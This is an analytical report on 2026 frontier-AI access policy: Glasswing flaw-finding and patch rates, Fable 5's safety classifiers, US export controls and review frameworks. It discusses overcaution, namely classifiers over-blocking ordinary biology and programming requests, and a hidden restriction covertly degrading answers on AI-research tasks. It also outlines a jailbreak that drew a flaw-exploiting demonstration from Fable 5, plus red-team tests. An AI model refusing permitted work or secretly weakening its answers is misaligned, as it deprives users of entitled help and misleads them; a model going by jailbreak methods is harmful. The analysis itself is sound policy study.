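Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that uses it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could build attacks from known Firefox flaws, using an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. The model ran code of its choosing in 72.4% of attempts, but nearly all of these successes relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, the rate fell below 5%.

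The security company AISLE questioned whether finding such flaws required a restricted model. It showed eight open models the relevant code for one of Anthropic's headline discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight identified the flaw, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. AISLE had made the task much easier by picking out the code first, whereas Mythos Preview had to search for the flaw. The experiment therefore shows that some of the expertise was already cheap and public, but not that a small model could replace Mythos Preview.

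GPT-5.5 is a more serious problem for Anthropic's argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI put the model on general sale in April, with its own safeguards.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, but not that it was uniquely dangerous for long. A rival had a comparable model within weeks, though Anthropic was still predicting in June that many other companies would have one in 6 to 12 months. After the rival's model appeared, the case for withholding Mythos Preview depended on whether safeguards like OpenAI's were good enough, and Anthropic wrote in May that no company had good enough safeguards.

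### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. By 22 May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to a progress update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The number repaired is mostly unknown, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without reporting it.

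Progress on open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in it. A mailing-list message from Openwall (2026) preserves the May figure for reports and repairs.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
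| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

After seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported and fewer than one in fifty of the possible flaws its models had found, and the patches protected only people who installed them.

Critics often cite a lower figure. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 repairs in November and concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with poor findings. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's detailed list marks 217 flaws as "fixed", but its headline count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

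The recent trend depends heavily on which count is used. Between early September and November, the detailed list grew by 15 fixes, from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the headline count rose by 208, from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. The larger count is probably more accurate, since maintainers often release a fix without announcing it. But Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself, and outsiders can't easily check the total.

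Garrity's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of all findings.

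Some maintainers had asked for reports that no person had checked first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had examined 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity.

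VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is poor evidence that Glasswing failed, since its aim was to find flaws before attackers did.

Anthropic blames the slow repairs on a shortage of people to check findings and write patches. In May, some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

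Organisations fixing their own code made the fastest repairs. Customers of Claude Security, which uses models on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had made 97 patches for flaws reported by Anthropic. These figures suggest that having paid staff with the authority to change the code mattered more than having access to the strongest model, although they don't compare the models directly. Wider access to Mythos Preview would have uncovered more flaws, but would not necessarily have led to many more repairs.

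### Opening Fable 5 to the public

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now strong enough. It had presumably finished tests that were already under way, since it had told customers in late May to expect a release within weeks. But customers could not tell from the two statements what had changed in those seven days. Shortly before the launch, the company had also confidentially filed to sell its shares to the public.

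Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for its Glasswing partners. Fable 5 used the same weights as Mythos 5. Separate classifiers checked for three subjects.

| Subject | What the classifiers looked for | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Exploiting flaws, and other steps in an attack such as scouting a network or moving through it | The model could make attacks easier and cheaper |
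| Biology and chemistry | Most requests related to either subject | Well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research |
| Distillation | Requests that seemed to belong to an attempt to copy the model | A copy might lack safeguards |

When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up another model to take over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes these arrangements.

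Fallback is gentler than refusal because a programmer whose request looks suspicious still gets an answer from a capable model. But it only works when the classifier flags a request, so it doesn't protect against attacks the classifier misses. In Anthropic's tests for that weakness before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic hoped to make a jailbreak slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much with one, but did not claim that the classifiers were unbreakable.

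The biology restriction was much wider than the one on Opus 4 a year earlier, which had covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was now worried about trained biologists as well as amateurs. In one of its tests, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

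Six teams are too few to prove much, and no team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Still, the result suggests that Mythos 5 can reduce the advantage of specialist knowledge. In another test, five teams planned a biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic concluded that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. Because of that doubt, it restricted most biology topics.

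Anthropic also began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including those made through other companies' cloud services. Some business customers previously had agreements under which it kept nothing. An attacker can divide a project into requests that look harmless one at a time, and Anthropic needs records to see the pattern. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Fable 5 was open to more people than Mythos Preview, but its users had to let Anthropic keep more of their data, and a law firm or hospital with strict duties of confidentiality might still be unable to accept those terms.

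### The safety margin

Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. The burden this puts on legitimate users depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,999. More than 99% of the 10,094 requests it flags are therefore harmless, even though it classifies 99% of harmless requests correctly. The next table compares this classifier with a narrower and a wider version, also using invented numbers.

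| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 6 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 3% | 99 | 29,997 | 303 |

Widening the margin from 1% to 3% catches four more harmful requests and blocks 19,998 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if the four would have helped someone make a pathogen, especially when the other users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, but not if the four were clumsy attempts to break into a game server. Anthropic applied a wide margin to whole subjects, so it accepted as many wrongly blocked requests for each minor danger it stopped as for each catastrophic one.

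In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. The classifier could still have a fairly high error rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with five requests will have at least one false alarm, as will about 40% of sessions with fifty. People who use the model all day will see far more interruptions than people who ask one or two questions.

As with the Opus 4 classifiers, the average hides a heavier burden on specialists. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes this point about Fable. If biologists and security workers account for 4% of sessions and most of those sessions fall back, the overall figure stays below 5% even though these users have little access to the new model.

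Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology requests, including basic ones, rather than try to separate textbook questions from dangerous ones. Noqta (2026) reports that an immunologist triggered a fallback by using the word "cancer", and that another researcher triggered one with a message that said only "Hello". These reports are anecdotal, and Noqta describes the fallbacks as silent, which conflicts with Anthropic's account. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

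Opus 4.8 could answer most textbook questions well, so a student would lose little. Researchers lost more, because Fable 5 was most useful for research and Opus 4.8 was a poorer substitute there. Anthropic said it would let a small number of biology researchers use Fable 5 without that block and would narrow the classifiers as soon as it could.

### The hidden restriction

Anthropic's launch announcement listed three restricted subjects, and the 319-page system card disclosed a fourth. Fable 5 would give weaker help with building leading AI models, including work such as preparing the systems that train a large model, spreading the training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording of this disclosure, which Willison (2026) preserves in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

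Fable 5 still answered flagged requests instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and users saw no notice. But Anthropic could make the answer worse by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or switching in a small amount of extra training. An engineer who asked for faster training code might get working code that was slower than Fable 5 could have written, and would have no way to know.

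Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It gave a safety reason, saying that faster progress at other companies could produce models as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but customers could ignore that ban.

Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. This advantage is real, but it depends on users not knowing when their answers are bad. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that users could not report false positives they couldn't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve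 earlier classifiers. The restriction could also expand without anyone outside the company noticing.

Critics protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several with very different views on AI. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger "to justify monopolistic behavior". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening everyone else's, so leading models would keep advancing and power would concentrate further.

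Safety researchers also objected, because much of their work involves training models and looks like the work Anthropic wanted to slow. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the friends in the field its author asked could tell whether their research would set off the restriction, and that they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. The 0.03% estimate leaves out this effect. A hidden restriction gives everyone who works near the subject a reason to doubt every answer, including the many that the restriction did not affect.

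By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for hacking and biology, and developers using the API would get a reason. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version might produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers. One commenter soon reported that a request for Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper had triggered a fallback.

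The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition. The critics' case is supported by the fact that the restriction applied to Anthropic's rivals but not to Anthropic, and that it enforced a contract term against competing products. A heading in Anthropic's system card also refers to the original version as "competitive use safeguards". The system card reports that Mythos 5 was well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. If the model gave its builders only modest help, letting others use it for the same work probably posed little danger.

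On the other side, Anthropic had described this concern in a risk report in February, four months before the protest, and a smaller gain in speed could still matter in a close race. A company interested only in its commercial lead might also have kept quiet about the restriction, since outsiders would have struggled to detect it. Safety and commercial motives would both lead to the same rule, so the rule alone isn't evidence of which mattered more. The safety reason would not apply to rivals with strong safeguards, so a better test would be whether Anthropic let them use the full model for this work, and the June policy made no exception for them.

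Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether. Users had little time to see how the visible version worked, because on 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers.

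## June to December 2026: governments decide who may use a model

The order of 12 June required Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies had made most earlier decisions about access, but for several weeks that summer US officials helped decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials relied on export-control law and on a review scheme that they called voluntary. They finished writing the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them at the time.

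### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government had tried to control leading models once before. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned which countries could buy advanced AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies from 18 allied countries faced looser rules. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption was based on marginal risk, since restricting a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one.

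The rule covered copies of the weights, so a customer in Brazil or India could still use an American model over the internet. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. In June 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini still expected a replacement.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed an order on leading AI models in May 2026. The White House had invited AI executives to the signing but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the race with China. The administration was divided. The privacy association IAPP cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on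 models such as Mythos, Sacks wanted few, and the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look.

The third group got most of what it wanted. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to write a secret test of hacking ability and to set the threshold a model must pass to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

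The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days (the May draft had allowed 90), and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release.

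Wilson Sonsini points out that giving this decision to the NSA instead of a civilian standards agency makes it an intelligence matter. The order does not define advanced hacking ability or set a deadline for telling a developer the result, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees would struggle to contest the result without knowing the test. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has reasons besides safety to want a month's access to a leading hacking model. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model but leaves them to be set later.

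Under one clause, nothing in the section on leading models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create such a system by order anyway. But Congress had already authorised export controls, which the clause does not mention, and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Wilson Sonsini thought a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls.

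Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, by contrast, called the order's "voluntarism" a fiction and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain influence over other matters, including content. Sanders was right about the text, which forces no company to do anything, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a power that is binding on companies.

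### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after it had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

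US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply even to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, since a US billing address does not show that a customer is American. Anthropic therefore shut both models off for everyone that evening, though older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

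Checking individual users would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that many companies had built the models into their own software, which might pass on a foreign employee's request without anyone noticing. The law firm knew of no earlier case of the US using export controls against a particular leading model.

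Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had seen their report. Officials feared that hostile groups would do the same, and that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse the models. They had apparently also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted such requests.

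Earlier in the year the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 17 June Amodei attended the G7 summit in France, where Trump met AI executives. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the controls stayed in place for nearly two more weeks.

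On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The government seems to have been relying on knowing who the users were. A hole in Fable's safeguards would not by itself explain this decision, because Mythos users could get help with hacking without a jailbreak.

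The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. A change in circumstances would therefore let the government act even if Anthropic had kept its promises.

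### Did the jailbreak make Fable 5 dangerous?

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic then asked eight other models to exploit that one flaw. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

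On that evidence, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so an attacker in China did not need to trick Fable 5 into doing this work.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Its first account, on 12 June, also made the problem sound slightly smaller, because it described the discovery of a few known, minor flaws and left out the working demonstration, which Anthropic mentioned only on 30 June. But outside experts had reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had read an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

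The government could reply that a small gap in the safeguards may lead to a larger one. Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than Kimi K2.7, and Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5. If a simple prompt got past the classifiers once, a patient attacker might find one that gave access to the rest of the model's hacking abilities. That worry was reasonable three days after the launch, however minor the first flaws were. To support it, though, officials needed some sign that the method worked on more dangerous requests. Anthropic said the method had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

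The ban was also poorly matched to the danger. It would have let an American criminal use the jailbreak while stopping a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 to summarise notes. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with fair and transparent procedures.

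Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also leaves programmers worse off, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Attackers lost little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

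### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon finding was. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
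- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

The Amazon method would score very low on capability gain. It might score high on ease, because Anthropic described it as mostly asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It might also score high on discoverability once Anthropic had made that description public. The overall score would depend on how the scale combines the individual scores, which Anthropic did not specify in its June outline. The next table uses invented scores from 0 to 3.

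| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A well-known trick that unlocks nothing new | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A difficult, obscure method that unlocks expert attacks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Adding the scores makes the two equally serious, which is clearly wrong. Multiplying them gives 0 and 6, which is better, because a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new should not worry anyone, however easy it is. But multiplying would also give zero to a devastating method whose discoverability is 0 because nobody else could find it yet. It would probably be more sensible to test for capability gain first, then use the other three scores to decide how quickly to respond.

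Capability gain is the same measure as marginal risk, so it has the same problem with baselines. A jailbreak's score will fall as open models improve, even if the jailbreak does not change. A developer will also be tempted to score jailbreaks of its own models low, and an official who expects blame for an attack will be tempted to score them high. Anthropic promised to begin countering the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them, and to set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It did not propose a score above which a government should withdraw a model.

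### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave them to only about 20 organisations. The Next Web (2026) described this as the first time an American company had launched a leading model with a government-managed list of users. Press reports said that officials had approved each organisation, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean either notifying officials or asking their permission.

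Sol, the strongest of the three models, warranted some caution. On one test of exploiting software flaws, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI still judged it to be below the "Critical" threshold because it found flaws and partial attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete attack on its own.

The case for restricting the other two models was weaker. Terra, the middle model, performed about as well in general as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and Luna was cheaper than Terra. Both became better at hacking when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so their general performance may understate the risk. But neither OpenAI nor the government explained why the restriction had to cover them.

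OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

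Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use new models, with no law or oversight. The restriction was modest, since a 12-day delay is shorter than the review the June order allows. But agencies had not yet written the framework meant to govern such requests, so OpenAI had no rules to cite if it thought the government had asked for too much.

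### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and discussed it with technology companies at the White House three days later. They would not say publicly what was in it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in Politico that the framework exempted open-weight models, citing three unnamed people (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). Open models were not yet as capable as the best closed ones, and a voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers. Still, the exemption is hard to defend as a permanent rule, because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

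In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up that hasn't seen the rules has to guess whether they will apply to its next model, so it can't plan a launch around them as a large company that knows them can.

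### Is it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government had removed one company's models and then asked another to delay its own. A company that received such a request could see what might happen if it refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June, calling the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

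There are two good objections. The first is that a real licensing system would punish a company for releasing a model without permission, and there is no known case of that under the framework. The second is that the June controls followed a specific report about a jailbreak, so they do not prove that the government punishes companies for declining a review. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

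Anthropic's behaviour after the controls ended is better evidence for the licensing argument. On 30 June, export controls no longer applied to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other partners at home and abroad. It had also promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. No law required it to do either. A company that seeks approval because it fears another order is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that a licence applicant usually knows the criteria and can appeal.

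The secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or making secret demands about what a model may say. Nobody has reported either happening, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. The think tank wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

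The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

News about federal oversight in December concerned a separate, voluntary pact that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed on 29 September. It included independent audits and protections against models getting into systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*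 (2026) relays a Semafor report that on 3 December the signatories agreed to deadlines for four of the pact's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The pact remained nonbinding and dealt more with how companies check their models than with who may use them.

### China and the European Union

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public, such as a model with published weights, would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the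 Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft resembles the abandoned Diffusion Rule more than it does the June order against Anthropic. The draft and the rule both focus on models leaving the country and let foreigners use models that stay on domestic servers. The June order stopped foreigners from using a hosted model at all.

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, examine the model themselves or send independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers and their conditions are public, and developers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. But the powers do not guarantee useful inspections. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, and that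 the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it.

| Measure | What it controls | Use of hosted models | Open-weight models | Are the rules public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025 | Export of the weights of the largest closed models | Not restricted | Exempt | Yes |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use of two named models by foreign nationals | Barred | Not affected | No general criteria |
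| US framework, August 2026 | Government access before release, by agreement | Release may be delayed | Reportedly exempt | No |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Export of 23 technologies | Not restricted | Exempt if already public | Yes, in draft |
| EU AI Act | Examination of general-purpose models, and withdrawal if necessary | Can be restricted | The most capable are covered | Yes |

### Allies and "securitisation"

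The June order made no exception for allies. Ten days after Anthropic announced the international expansion of Project Glasswing, neither British nor Chinese banks were allowed to use Mythos 5. When the model became available again on 26 June, only American organisations could use it. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch".

Allies had reason to look for alternatives. RUSI points to a new European package to support home-grown AI and a British group, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" leading model. Elsewhere, governments can build on Chinese open models, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. The intelligence firm Stratfor argued in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the American restrictions could help Chinese competitors win foreign markets.

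This movement began before the June order. Singapore had already chosen Qwen, and European politicians had worried about American technology for years. The order gave that worry a concrete example. A company abroad that depends on an American model now has to plan for losing it without notice, even if its government is on good terms with Washington. Microsoft had promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services, but Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours.

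RUSI calls what happened "securitisation", a term in security studies for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group should handle it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure. RUSI accepts that leading models deserve some attention from security agencies, but it objects that a few officials and companies now decide who may use the models on terms nobody else can see.

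RUSI expects three harmful effects: access rules will differ between companies and between governments, countries outside the United States will be shut out, and companies negotiating alone will have little power to resist official demands. The third seems the best supported so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both did what the government wanted in June despite disagreeing with it. RUSI argues that a shared standard would give companies firmer grounds for refusing an unreasonable request, though it would not remove the pressure.

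RUSI also worries that attention to the newest models draws effort away from ordinary security, such as stronger logins and protection against phishing. This is plausible, given how slowly people were repairing the flaws Mythos had already found. But officials were at least trying to improve ordinary security too, since the June order also directed agencies to strengthen federal networks and created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.

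Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train a model to fail them, and attackers might learn something from the tasks. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure, such as a level of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Officials could also explain, without helping attackers, how they choose trusted partners, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

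## July to December 2026: what companies loosened, what they kept and whether it worked

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter hacking classifier than it had at launch. Over the next two months Anthropic relaxed many of the limits that ordinary users had complained about but kept its blocks on research biology and on writing attacks. In September OpenAI shelved a model because of how the model itself behaved. Meanwhile attackers were using AI more, through cheap open models and resold accounts, so it is hard to tell how much harm the restrictions prevented.

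### Rewriting the biology classifier

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to an older model. The over-blocking became a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who said in August that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the block on 7 August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. The company then retrained the classifier on new examples made from the revised constitution and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

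In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If that figure is right, Anthropic was willing to answer at least 85% of the biology requests that the first classifier had diverted two months earlier. But in its September announcement, the company gave the same 85% only for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which would make the overall drop smaller. Anthropic didn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

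Anthropic defends the original block by saying it could release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise classifier. That seems a fair tradeoff for most customers, who got a strong model for everything except biology.

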